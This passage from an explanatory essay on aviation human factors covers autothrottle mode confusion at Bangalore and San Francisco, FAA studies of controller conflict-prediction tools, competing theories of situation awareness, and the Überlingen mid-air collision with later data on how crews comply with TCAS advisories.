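Differences between the accidents make some simple remedies look less convincing. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation pointed out that setting 6,000 feet at Bangalore would have prevented the accident, because an A320 cannot enter idle open descent towards an altitude above it. The San Francisco crew had taken the equivalent precaution, and it caused the unwanted climb that led the pilot to pull back the thrust levers. The 777 also has linked control columns and thrust levers that move with the autothrottle, but these cues, which the A320 lacks, did not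 prevent the Asiana accident. When the autothrottle is in HOLD, a lever at idle doesn't move, and a pilot who expects it to move later may not see anything wrong.

The aircraft also had different automatic protection. The A320's protection worked at Bangalore, but it increased thrust too late. The 777's autothrottle can normally engage automatically when the speed gets too low, but not in HOLD. The NTSB estimated that, if available, this function would have added thrust about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the San Francisco accident.

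### What one pilot can know from one switch

The table shows what happens if the pilots switch off one or both flight directors, starting with both on, the autopilot off, and the A320 in idle open descent or the 777 in HOLD.

| Flying pilot's flight director | Monitoring pilot's flight director | A320 | 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Thrust stays at idle | Levers stay where the pilot left them |
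| Off | On | Thrust stays at idle | Levers stay where the pilot left them |
| On | Off | Thrust stays at idle | Levers stay where the pilot left them |
| Off | Off | Speed mode | Speed mode |

Both crews had one flight director off and the other on. Speed mode returns only when both are off, so a pilot whose own switch is still on can tell that it has not returned. Turning his switch off is half of what is needed, but it leaves him knowing less about the mode, because the result then depends on his colleague's switch.

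Looking at both switches is better, but it doesn't always show which mode the autothrottle is in. On the 777, the autothrottle stays in speed mode if the monitoring pilot turns a flight director back on after both have been off. So when one flight director is on and the other is off, the autothrottle can be in either mode, depending on what happened earlier. To know which, the pilots have to remember the sequence or read the mode display.

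An A320 also has two autopilots, and either one can keep the aircraft in idle open descent. The autopilots and the two flight directors can each be on or off, which gives 16 combinations, and only one of them restores speed mode. Gopujkar had to work out which of the other 15 he was in at a height of less than 200 feet.

### Searching a design for mode confusion

Engineers can look for such traps before an aircraft flies. In formal analysis of mode confusion, they write two models. One describes the machine's possible states and how each action or event moves it from one state to another. The other describes what the user believes about the machine, based on training and on what the displays show. They then run both models together through every possible sequence of actions and look for points where the two no longer match.

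A very small version of this search works for the flight directors. In the machine model, the autothrottle returns to speed mode only when both flight directors are off. Suppose the user's model is "when I switch off my flight director, the autothrottle will hold the speed". If both start on and the pilot switches off his own, the user's model moves to speed mode while the machine model stays at idle, so the search finds a mismatch after a single action.

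Correcting the pilot's belief solves only part of the problem. If he knows the rule but can see only his own switch, "mine off, hers on" and "both off" look the same to him, but he has to add thrust himself in the first case and can leave it to the autothrottle in the second. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, sets out a general method for finding such states. A good interface must let the user distinguish states that require different responses, but it need not show every state of the machine.

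Real autopilots have far too many states to check by hand. In 2002 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed that a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, could check them. He tried it on a surprise that NASA researchers had observed in simulated flights of another airliner, the MD-88. Changing another setting while the autopilot was levelling off at an assigned altitude could cancel the levelling-off, and the aircraft would climb past that altitude. The program found this sequence, which resembles what probably happened at Bangalore, where a new setting during levelling-off also seems to have changed the mode.

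The method is good at finding rare combinations that test pilots might never try. But its results depend on the user's model, and someone has to decide what beliefs that model contains. The experiments in the previous section suggest that even experienced pilots hold different and incomplete beliefs. Analyzing a team also requires more than one user's model, since each pilot has beliefs about the machine, the colleague's switch and who will press it.

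On both aircraft, the mode display distinguished speed mode from the dangerous alternatives. An analysis that assumes the pilot knows everything on the display would therefore find no fault with the design. It would miss the lapses of attention and understanding that the eye-tracking experiment found. It also would not normally include a switch that fails to respond or the eight seconds an engine needs to accelerate, though at Bangalore these may have mattered as much as the logic.

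### What crew training can do

An obvious response to both accidents is that the pilots should have worked together better. Airlines have trained crews to do so since around 1980. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem and the other crew members did not get him to act on the fuel. The following year, NASA held a workshop on similar accidents, in which crews had failed to use the people and information available to them. United began its training programme in 1981. The approach became known as cockpit resource management, later renamed crew resource management (CRM).

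Crew resource management (CRM) training teaches crews to brief each other, divide the work, check one another's actions and speak up when something looks wrong. It also teaches captains to invite crew members to challenge them. Crews often practise these skills on a full simulated flight, with a problem that one pilot could not easily handle alone.

The training does change what pilots say and do. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in a 2008 meta-analysis and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The change in attitudes is the weakest evidence, because a questionnaire after a course may partly measure whether participants have learned the expected answers. Better behaviour in a simulator is more convincing.

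It is much harder to tell whether CRM prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in 2001 and could not determine its effect on safety. Airline accidents are so rare that a study would need a huge number of flights to detect a difference. Nearly all airline crews now get the training, so there are also hardly any untrained crews to compare them with. Accidents have fallen since the 1970s, which is consistent with CRM helping, but aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also improved over that period.

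Bhat found that the Bangalore pilots got on well, and Gopujkar, the senior man, spoke up about both the mode and the switches, so the accident does not fit the usual story of an overbearing captain and a junior pilot afraid to speak. The pilots needed a clear rule about who would switch off the flight directors, and a habit of dealing with the speed before the automation. After the accident, the ministry agreed to issue a circular telling pilots to take manual control if an unwanted mode engaged below 1,000 feet, rather than investigate the automation. This rule is useful for a crew because neither pilot has to diagnose the mode before acting.

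At San Francisco, the NTSB listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a delayed decision to abandon the landing among the probable causes. It also found that the pilots' nonstandard communication when changing autopilot and autothrottle settings contributed to the accident. Confusion over their roles was probably part of the reason. When the flying pilot selected flight level change without announcing it, the instructor lost a chance to question a mode that pilots should not use on final approach. The NTSB also blamed poor supervision by the instructor, fatigue, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of the automation, so the pilots would have needed more than better teamwork to understand what HOLD did.

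In both crews, the monitoring pilot was also teaching the pilot who was flying. Airbus suggested that Gopujkar may have delayed mentioning the mode to see whether Fernandez would notice it. A supervisor has good reason to let a trainee find a mistake, but a supervisor who waits silently looks the same as one who hasn't noticed it, and the trainee may take the silence to mean that everything is fine.

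### What the second pilot contributes

Gordon Corps, an Airbus test pilot, told the Bangalore inquiry that having two pilots is meant to protect against human error, just as duplicating equipment protects against equipment failure. Yet "both of these experienced pilots made a similar mistake at the same time".

Manufacturers have proposed that, on long flights, one pilot could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Research for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and published in 2025, could not sufficiently show that, with current cockpit designs, this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included the loss of cross-checking, the risk of the lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, and the time the resting pilot would need to wake up and understand the situation.

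This research is indirect evidence about mode confusion. It covered cruise, when crews usually have more time than on approach, and although it failed to demonstrate equal safety, it did not measure how many more accidents would occur. But it does identify things a second pilot contributes even on an uneventful flight, including an up-to-date picture of what the aircraft is doing. A pilot returning from a rest would have to rebuild that picture from the displays and from what the other pilot remembered to mention.

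The two accidents also reflect slightly better on second pilots than Corps's remark does. At Bangalore, with 25 seconds left and enough height to recover, Gopujkar said aloud that the aircraft was in idle open descent. At San Francisco, the instructor called out the speed and added thrust, though only in the last seconds.

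## Two controllers at one radar sector: the FAA's tests of decision tools

The pilots at Bangalore and San Francisco had much the same instruments, and each pair was trying to land one aircraft. Two air traffic controllers who share a sector, by contrast, have different jobs, and a new tool may appear on only one controller's screen. Around 2000, the FAA studied how such a tool, which predicts when aircraft will come too close together, affects a pair of controllers.

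### How two people run a sector

En-route controllers handle aircraft cruising between airports, or climbing to or descending from cruise. One person can run a quiet sector, and a supervisor adds a second when traffic builds. The radar controller, whom the FAA calls the R-side, watches the radar display, talks to pilots by radio and keeps aircraft at the same altitude at least five nautical miles apart. The data controller, or D-side, telephones neighbouring sectors, accepts aircraft from them, hands others on, keeps the flight records up to date and helps watch the radar.

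The data controller's decisions affect what the radar controller has to handle. For instance, accepting an aircraft from a neighbouring sector gives the radar controller another aircraft to manage. The data controller therefore has to tell the radar controller about each such action immediately.

When this communication fails, it is hard to find out how. *The Effects of Workload and Decision Support Automation* (Bailey, Willems and Peterson, 2001) lists the FAA's records of cases from January 1998 to October 2000 in which controllers' errors let aircraft get too close. Investigators linked 135 cases in en-route centres to poor coordination, including 40 in which the problem was within the team at one sector. But nobody had recorded what those controllers said to each other, so investigators had to rely on the controllers' memories.

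A conflict-prediction tool projects each aircraft's path about 20 minutes ahead. The version the FAA tested marked an aircraft in red if it would pass within 5 nautical miles of another, and in yellow if the distance would be between 5 and 12. The data controller could also enter a trial plan, such as a new altitude, and see whether it removed the conflict. All of this appeared on the data controller's screen. The radar controller would learn of a predicted conflict only when the data controller mentioned it or it became apparent on the radar.

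### The FAA simulation

Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 controllers who averaged 15 years' experience but had never trained on a decision support tool. After a week of training, they worked in pairs, and each controller did both jobs in turn. In light traffic, the imaginary sector held about 25 aircraft, the fewest for which a supervisor would keep two controllers there. In heavy traffic, it held about 35, enough that a supervisor would be about to add a third controller. The pairs worked with paper flight strips, with an electronic list that included conflict warnings, or with the full tool, which added a map of predicted conflicts and the trial plans.

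To measure awareness, the researchers put questions on both controllers' screens during each run. Some questions concerned a pair of aircraft. For others, the controller had to click on every aircraft that met a condition, such as not following its clearance. Heavy traffic made controllers slower to answer questions about what would happen next. Controllers answered better in the radar job than in the data job.

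Willems and Heiney conclude that more automation lowered awareness too, but their detailed results support this only weakly. Controllers answered fewer of the whole-sector questions correctly with more automation, but the drop did not meet the researchers' stricter standard for statistical significance. On questions about pairs of aircraft, controllers answered faster with the full tool than with the electronic list, and about as fast as with paper. Ten of the sixteen controllers also missed some conditions, and the researchers replaced the missing data with averages.

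The six controllers who completed every condition answered more questions correctly as radar controllers when the sector had no automation, but the tool made no difference to their answers as data controllers. This is only a trend among six people, but it suggests that the tool reduced the awareness of the person who was not using it. Willems and Heiney think that a data controller without the tool could give full attention to the radar display and help with tasks such as moving overlapping aircraft labels apart.

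Eye tracking supports this explanation. Data controllers looked more at the radar when they had paper strips and more at the tool when they had the full version, a strong and statistically clear effect. In heavy traffic, they shifted their attention back towards the radar. They looked at the tool's list of aircraft more than at its map, and made little use of the trial plans.

The controllers reported working harder with the full tool than with paper. They also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, when a warning would be most useful, although its calculations had not changed. Willems and Heiney point out that radar controllers traditionally rely on the data controller for immediate help when traffic is heavy. Unless the job changes, the data controller then has to choose between helping the radar controller and watching the tool, and will probably not use the tool.

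The ratings from an expert who observed the pairs were more favourable. Where they differed between conditions, they tended to favour the automated ones, but the ratings of attention and awareness did not differ. Willems and Heiney explain that the observer mainly watched the radar controller, who worked as if everything was normal. They had wrongly assumed that any change in the team would show in both controllers' behaviour. A supervisor watching a pair of controllers could easily make the same mistake.

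The tool did seem to help controllers plan when they had time. Telephone calls to neighbouring sectors lasted longest when traffic was light and the pair had the full tool, perhaps because the data controller had worked out a detailed solution to discuss. All the controllers were new to the tool, and practice might have reduced the extra effort.

### What the controllers said to each other

A data controller who looks away from the radar could compensate by telling the radar controller more. Bailey and colleagues analysed videos of the same experiment to see how the tool affected communication. They classified 3,194 exchanges by topic, grammatical form and whether the controllers used words, gestures or both.

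In heavy traffic, the controllers talked more about specific aircraft and altitude changes, but the total number of exchanges did not rise significantly. The tool did not significantly change the total either. Pairs averaged 63 exchanges with paper strips and 61 with the full tool in light traffic, and 69 with paper and 61 with the full tool in heavy traffic. There was weak evidence that pairs with the full tool talked more about traffic, altitudes and routes when traffic was light.

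In these figures, the tool drew the two controllers' attention to different screens, and they talked no more than before. That is worrying if it is real, but the study was far too small to show that the amount of talk had not changed. The researchers had calculated that they needed 18 pairs, had money for eight, and got usable data from five. A count of exchanges also does not distinguish vital warnings from routine remarks.

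The laboratory may also have changed how the controllers communicated. In an earlier study at a working en-route centre, controllers used gestures alone in about 14 percent of exchanges, compared with less than 3 percent in the simulation, where the partners had not known each other beforehand. Pointing at an aircraft works only if the other person is looking at the same display, so a tool that draws one controller's eyes away could reduce communication even if neither controller intends it.

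### Using the information but not the advice

The FAA's tool predicted conflicts and checked the controller's own solutions. A later NASA tool also proposed solutions. *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools into NextGen Air Traffic Control* (Gomez, Martin and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation in which five radar controllers each ran a sector near Cleveland. A second controller joined a sector when a supervisor thought it necessary. Over eight days the controllers worked through four stages, each with more automation and more traffic than the last.

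| Stage | Traffic, compared with normal | Who solved conflicts | Conflicts detected | Self-rated awareness (-5 to 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current day | Same | The controller | 390 | 4.9 |
| Minimum | 1.2 times | The controller, who could test a new route or altitude | 486 | 7.0 |
| Moderate | 1.5 times | The controller, who could ask the tool for a solution | 727 | 5.6 |
| Maximum | About 2 times | The tool, with the controller handling exceptions | 720 | 10.9 |

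Workload rose almost to the current-day level in the moderate stage, although the researchers had expected controllers to find each stage easier than the one before. This stage also had 15 of the study's 25 losses of separation. The maximum stage had almost as many conflicts but far fewer losses.

In the moderate stage, controllers asked for the tool's solution in only 22 percent of conflicts and rejected it in 54 percent of those cases, so they accepted its advice in about one conflict in ten. They rated both the accuracy of this advice and their confidence in it at about 5.5 out of 7, so distrust doesn't seem to be the reason. They readily used the displays that showed where a conflict was and how soon it would occur. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the controllers kept working out their own solutions and had to monitor the tool as well. If so, the advice added a task without removing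 one, which is also a risk with newer AI tools for controllers.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because several things changed at once. The moderate stage had 50% more traffic than the first. Only about half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link, so controllers had to use two procedures. They also had little practice with the new tool.

The awareness scores should also be read with caution. They come from a questionnaire in which controllers rate their understanding, their spare capacity and the demands on their attention. The score is the sum of the first two ratings minus the third, so a controller who has little to do can score highly without knowing much about the traffic.

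### Freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests people's awareness instead of relying on their own judgment of it. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays and asks questions, such as where the aircraft are and which have not yet carried out a clearance. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

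*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for methods that question people in this way, particularly SAGAT. It also found concerns about how practical SAGAT is. For example, real traffic can't be frozen. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, therefore tested whether recordings of brain activity could measure awareness without interrupting the work.

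Willems and Heiney used SAGAT alongside their own questions. Their computer could not pause a run, so they asked the SAGAT questions at the end and varied the length of the runs to stop controllers from preparing. The controllers marked only about 20 percent of aircraft positions correctly, even with a tolerance of seven miles, and did slightly worse on callsigns. Yet they usually knew whether the aircraft they remembered had received their clearances and were following them.

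This result is strange if people must perceive the details of a situation before they can understand it. The controllers may have taken in the details and discarded them after drawing a conclusion. They may have known where aircraft were relative to one another but been unable to mark the positions on a smaller screen. Or they may have used the radar display as an external memory. A controller who can find an aircraft at a glance has little reason to memorize its position, and SAGAT removes the display before the questions. A rival method, the Situation Presence Assessment Method, leaves the display on and times the answers, so a person who knows where to look does well.

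SAGAT can also miss what teammates know about each other, which matters to a team. All the questions in this experiment were about the traffic. The researchers didn't ask the data controller whether the radar controller already knew about a conflict, or ask the radar controller what the data controller was working on.

### The same picture or compatible pictures

Hiding the display makes sense if awareness is only in a person's head. If it also depends on the display, hiding the display removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Researchers disagree about which view is right, for teams as well as individuals.

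Endsley's school holds that awareness belongs to individuals, and that team members need the same awareness only of the items that both their jobs require. Each controller can therefore ignore much of what the other knows. But suppose the radar controller clears an aircraft to descend to FL310, while the data controller thinks it is staying at FL350 and accepts another aircraft at FL310 on a crossing path. Each decision is sensible given what that controller believes, but together they create a conflict. Researchers using Endsley's approach can detect such a mismatch before it does harm by asking both controllers the same question and comparing their answers.

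Stanton, Stewart and colleagues developed the rival view that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006). People with different jobs use the same information for different purposes, so on this view their understandings of the situation need only be compatible. For example, the radar controller sees an aircraft descending to FL310 as following its clearance, while the data controller sees it as one that the next sector will soon have to accept. Making both controllers keep track of everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

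Researchers of this school study transactions, which are exchanges of information between people, or between people and tools. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton apply the idea to a 2007 collision at a railway crossing near Kerang, Australia. A truck driver failed to stop for a train, and 11 passengers died. He had driven the route every week for seven years without meeting a train, and when he checked the warning lights he did not perceive them as flashing. A jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues found that reports of earlier near misses had not reached the people who needed them, that a risk-assessment tool had understated the danger, and that physical features at the crossing obscured the train. They conclude that the system lost awareness, and that blaming the driver would have left those faults in place.

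In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that her critics had misunderstood her model. The two schools are closer than their language suggests. Endsley's school doesn't require people to have identical pictures of everything, and two people's pictures are compatible only if they agree on the facts they both act on, such as the altitude to which an aircraft is descending.

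They differ more over what researchers should measure. Salmon and colleagues consider it an advantage that they need not assess what any individual is thinking, but an exchange can take place without anyone understanding it. At Bangalore, Fernandez asked for a descent rate and Gopujkar answered, apparently about a different request. An observer who only counted transactions would have recorded a request and a reply. But testing each controller's knowledge would not reveal that a warning was on a screen the radar controller could not see.

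The FAA results do not settle the disagreement between Endsley and Salmon and colleagues. If radar controllers did know less when their partner had the tool, Endsley could describe this as a loss in one person's awareness, while Salmon and colleagues could say that help no longer reached that person. Both could reasonably recommend showing the conflict warnings on the radar display.

### Whether awareness explains anything

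Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have a more basic objection. In 2004 they called situational awareness a folk model, a commonsense label that seems to explain behaviour but only redescribes it. For example, an investigator may say that a pilot lost awareness because he was complacent, then cite the loss of awareness as evidence of his complacency. Dekker also worries about blame. In an example that Salmon and colleagues adapt from him, a lawyer gets a doctor to agree that good awareness is essential, then brings up a fact about the patient's distant past that the doctor did not know.

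Salmon and colleagues share the concern about blame. They try to escape the circular reasoning by saying that the system lost awareness because awareness emerges from interactions between its parts. That explanation is no better than the one it replaces, since it would fit any accident. Their account of Kerang is much more useful because it identifies which information did not reach which people.

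Experiments answer the charge of circularity better. When researchers freeze a simulation partway through, they score a person's awareness before anyone knows how the run will end, so a low score can't simply be a description of a bad result. If the scores predict performance, we learn something new. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

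Dekker argues that defining awareness as whatever a test measures makes the concept consistent without showing that it corresponds to anything real. The association between awareness and performance also doesn't prove that awareness causes good performance, since heavy traffic could reduce both. But a measure that helps predict errors can be useful even if researchers disagree about what it represents.

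### A test that could separate the views

Researchers could test the three positions with pairs of controllers in a simulated sector, with a tool on only one controller's screen. They would first have to list the items that both controllers need to know. Otherwise, Endsley's supporters could explain away a harmless disagreement by saying the item was not one both needed to know, and Stanton's could call the controllers' pictures of the situation incompatible whenever they led to an error. The researchers would then ask both partners the same questions at the same moments, record every exchange between the people and their tools, and count the losses of separation that followed.

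It would be revealing to compare pairs who agree about the listed items with pairs who disagree, in cases where the right information still reaches whoever has to act on it. The result would favour Endsley if the pairs who disagree lose separation more often, and Stanton and Salmon if they do equally well. Dekker and Hollnagel would have a strong case if neither agreement nor exchanges predicted errors better than simple facts, such as the number of aircraft and what each screen showed.

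Willems and Heiney collected most of the data needed to measure shared awareness. They questioned both controllers during the runs, recorded their conversations and counted conflicts. But they compared the awareness answers of radar controllers as a group with those of data controllers as a group, and did not check how often the two partners at a sector gave the same answer.

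## The Überlingen collision: cockpit advice the controller could not see

In the FAA's simulations, the conflict warnings appeared on one controller's screen, but the other controller sat nearby and could ask about them. Airliners also carry their own warning systems, and a controller usually learns what they have advised only when a pilot reports it by radio. On 1 July 2002, the system on a Tupolev Tu-154 advised its crew to climb just after a controller in Zurich had ordered them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a Boeing 757 whose crew was following their own system's advice to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

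### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes it in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Each airliner has a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the reply time to calculate how far away they are, and recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. It does not depend on ground radar or on the controller.

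Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, announced as "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which gives the crew a vertical manoeuvre to fly, such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew gets a climb and the other a descent, but neither crew sees the other's advisory.

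The scheme depends heavily on how the crews respond. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the standard assumption that a pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft in level flight would reach that rate about eight seconds after the advisory and move about 700 feet up or down within 35 seconds. The two aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart if both crews comply, and about 700 feet apart if one crew does nothing. But if one crew complies and the other flies the reverse of its advisory at the same rate, the aircraft stay at the same altitude until their paths cross.

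TCAS can strengthen an advisory to 2,500 feet per minute if the first manoeuvre is not working, or reverse it. In 2002, it did not send advisories or these changes to controllers' screens. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* suggests why this seemed acceptable. According to an early flight manual supplement, a typical advisory would take an aircraft only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, so controllers would hardly notice. At Überlingen, both aircraft descended 1,110 feet.

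### One controller in Zurich

The collision happened over Germany, near Lake Constance, in airspace that the Zurich control centre handled for the German authorities. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one went to rest in a lounge at about 21:15 (all times are UTC, two hours behind local time). Management had tolerated this for years. The remaining controller had one assistant, who was not qualified to control traffic.

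Neither controller had known that a delayed Airbus A320 would land at Friedrichshafen. The remaining controller had to guide it from the next workstation, on a different radio frequency, so he rolled his chair back and forth between the two workstations. Pilots on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same moment.

Technicians were also changing the centre's computer systems that night, which took away several things that might have alerted him:

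- The visual conflict alert, which normally appears on the radar screen two minutes ahead, was off. An audible alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.
- The main telephone system was off, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the A320, which took up much of his attention.
- Controllers in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert on their own equipment about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

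The main telephones were technically working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told the controller he could use them. Calls from Karlsruhe then reached the system, but he did not answer. The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

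The Zurich controller also lacked information about his own control room. An internal memorandum mentioned that the radar would run in a fallback mode, but it did not mention the telephones or spell out that the visual alert would disappear. Both controllers said they had not known about the written instructions. Two extra staff were there to help with the technical work, but nobody had explained their roles to the Zurich controller, who believed he had to do the system manager's job himself.

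The centre had rules for running a sector with one controller, which the BFU reprinted in its appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. The rules required working communications and a working visual alert, so conditions that night did not meet them. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) rightly criticizes the German investigation for including little on how an air traffic service should assess the risks before such work. A second controller at the next workstation could have handled the A320, and arranging that in the afternoon would have been much easier than discovering the need for it at night.

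### The last minute

The Tupolev was flying west and the Boeing north, both at FL360. Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat. An instructor in the right seat was supervising him and, in the BFU's opinion, was in charge. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them, along with a navigator and a flight engineer. The Boeing was a cargo aircraft with two pilots. Its first officer had just left his seat to use the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

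| Seconds before collision | Event | Who could know about it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory | Each crew, for its own aircraft |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to FL350 | The controller and both crews |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | Each crew, for its own aircraft |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it | The controller and both crews |
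| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster | The Boeing crew |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew about traffic to their right at FL360 | The controller and both crews |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Both crews, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster | The Tupolev crew |

The Tupolev crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display about two and a half minutes before the collision and seen that it was at their altitude. When the controller told them to descend, the instructor passed on the order, and the commander pushed the control column forward in the same second that TCAS advised a climb. The copilot pointed out that TCAS "says climb". The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?"

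Six seconds after the advisory, the commander pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. One second later, the controller repeated his order because nobody had acknowledged the first one. The instructor acknowledged the second order, and the commander pushed the column forward again. We cannot tell from the recordings what the commander was thinking, but he may have been wavering, and the second order may have persuaded him to keep descending. If the crew had acknowledged the first order promptly, the controller would have had no reason to repeat it.

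The Tupolev crew knew about their own two conflicting instructions, but not that the Boeing's crew had an advisory to descend. The controller then wrongly told them the traffic was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. He also gave its altitude as FL360, which it had already left. In the cockpit, the copilot correctly said the other aircraft was on the left, and the navigator correctly said it was going to pass beneath them.

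The controller knew only about his own order. He had an acknowledgement, and as far as he knew the Boeing was staying at FL360, so he went back to the A320. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it could update only about three times between the resolution advisories and the collision. He was dealing with the A320 when the Boeing's crew reported their descent.

What the Boeing's crew understood is harder to establish. They were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller order it to descend. Russia argued, in a statement appended to the BFU's report, that they therefore had a real chance to avoid the collision. That seems too harsh. The controller's first order named an aircraft without giving its position, and it ended just as the Boeing's own advisory began, when only the captain was at the controls. Even if he had realized that the order was for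 the aircraft he was trying to avoid, he would have had to count on its crew disobeying TCAS. If he had climbed and they had then obeyed, he could have caused the collision.

Switzerland also pointed out that the controller had cleared the Tupolev to 35,000 feet, but it was still descending at about 1,900 feet per minute when it reached that altitude, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. If the Tupolev's crew had levelled off as instructed, they would have been about 110 feet higher. The aircraft might just have missed each other, but 110 feet is not a safe margin.

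### Two crews with different rules

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against their TCAS advisory. But the crew's manual supported what they did. According to the FAA, it described following the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed clear American guidance to obey the advisory. Each crew roughly followed its training, and neither could have known that the other's training was different.

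The confusion went back to the origins of TCAS. Official documents and the manufacturer's guide for pilots described it as a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could reasonably take that to mean that TCAS matters only if the controller is silent. At a US congressional hearing in 1992, representatives of pilots and airlines called TCAS a last resort, and the pilots' representative wanted crews to treat its warnings as mandatory. If TCAS is a last resort, a resolution advisory is itself evidence that the controller has failed to keep the aircraft apart, so it makes little sense to let the controller's order override it.

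The crews lacked a shared mental model as well as shared awareness. Two crews can avoid each other without knowing each other's advisories if both always obey their own. At Überlingen, neither crew knew what manoeuvre the other was making, and they had no common rule that would have made this knowledge unnecessary.

### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, two Japan Air Lines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way. A controller in Tokyo received a conflict alert about a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight, confused their flight numbers, and told the 747 to descend. TCAS then advised the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory, but the 747's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

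The two Japanese crews could see each other. Just before their paths crossed, the 747's crew descended abruptly to pass underneath, which seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants. At Überlingen, the crews did not see enough in the dark to avoid the collision. Both Japanese crews worked for the same airline, so a difference between company manuals probably doesn't explain their near-collision. Even without such a difference, a crew may find it hard to disobey a controller who has just given them an urgent order.

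The Japanese investigators spent several months drafting recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, stressing that crews must always comply with an advisory. They issued the recommendations a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. A faster investigation might not have prevented the collision, since ICAO would have had to change its documents, and airlines their manuals and training. But regulators already knew that training was uneven. The NTSB had called for better TCAS training in 1993, and ICAO had published training objectives in 1997 after several authorities found deficiencies.

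### The advisory prevails

On 1 October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to give advisories priority over controllers' instructions, which is now the rule. In its guidance, the airline association IATA tells pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with an instruction, and to notify the controller immediately. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, describes the same duty in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

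The rule is a good remedy because it works even when no one has a complete picture. A crew that gets a climb advisory doesn't need to know what the controller knows and can rely on the other crew to follow its own advisory. But the rule works only if nearly all crews follow it, and in a Swiss incident in 2011 a crew again departed from its advisory.

EUROCONTROL has the best data on how often this happens. Michalski and Drozdowski studied 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. For each one, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with what TCAS required, using two scoring methods.

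| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advisory | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | No separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The two figures for "opposite" differ so much because only the lenient method allows for reaction time and acceleration. Most of the advisories told a crew to level off, typically because the aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. If a crew is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and starts to slow the climb, the aircraft will still be going up eight seconds later. The strict method counts this as the opposite direction, while the lenient method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changes the wrong way. Even the standard pilot described earlier could fail the strict test, because he needs about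 8.1 seconds to reach the required descent from level flight.

The strict figures still spread widely. The controllers' federation IFATCA warned that 34 percent of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, which makes it sound as if a third of pilots were repeating the Tupolev crew's mistake. IATA now recommends the lenient method and planned to add it to its data service for airlines in 2025.

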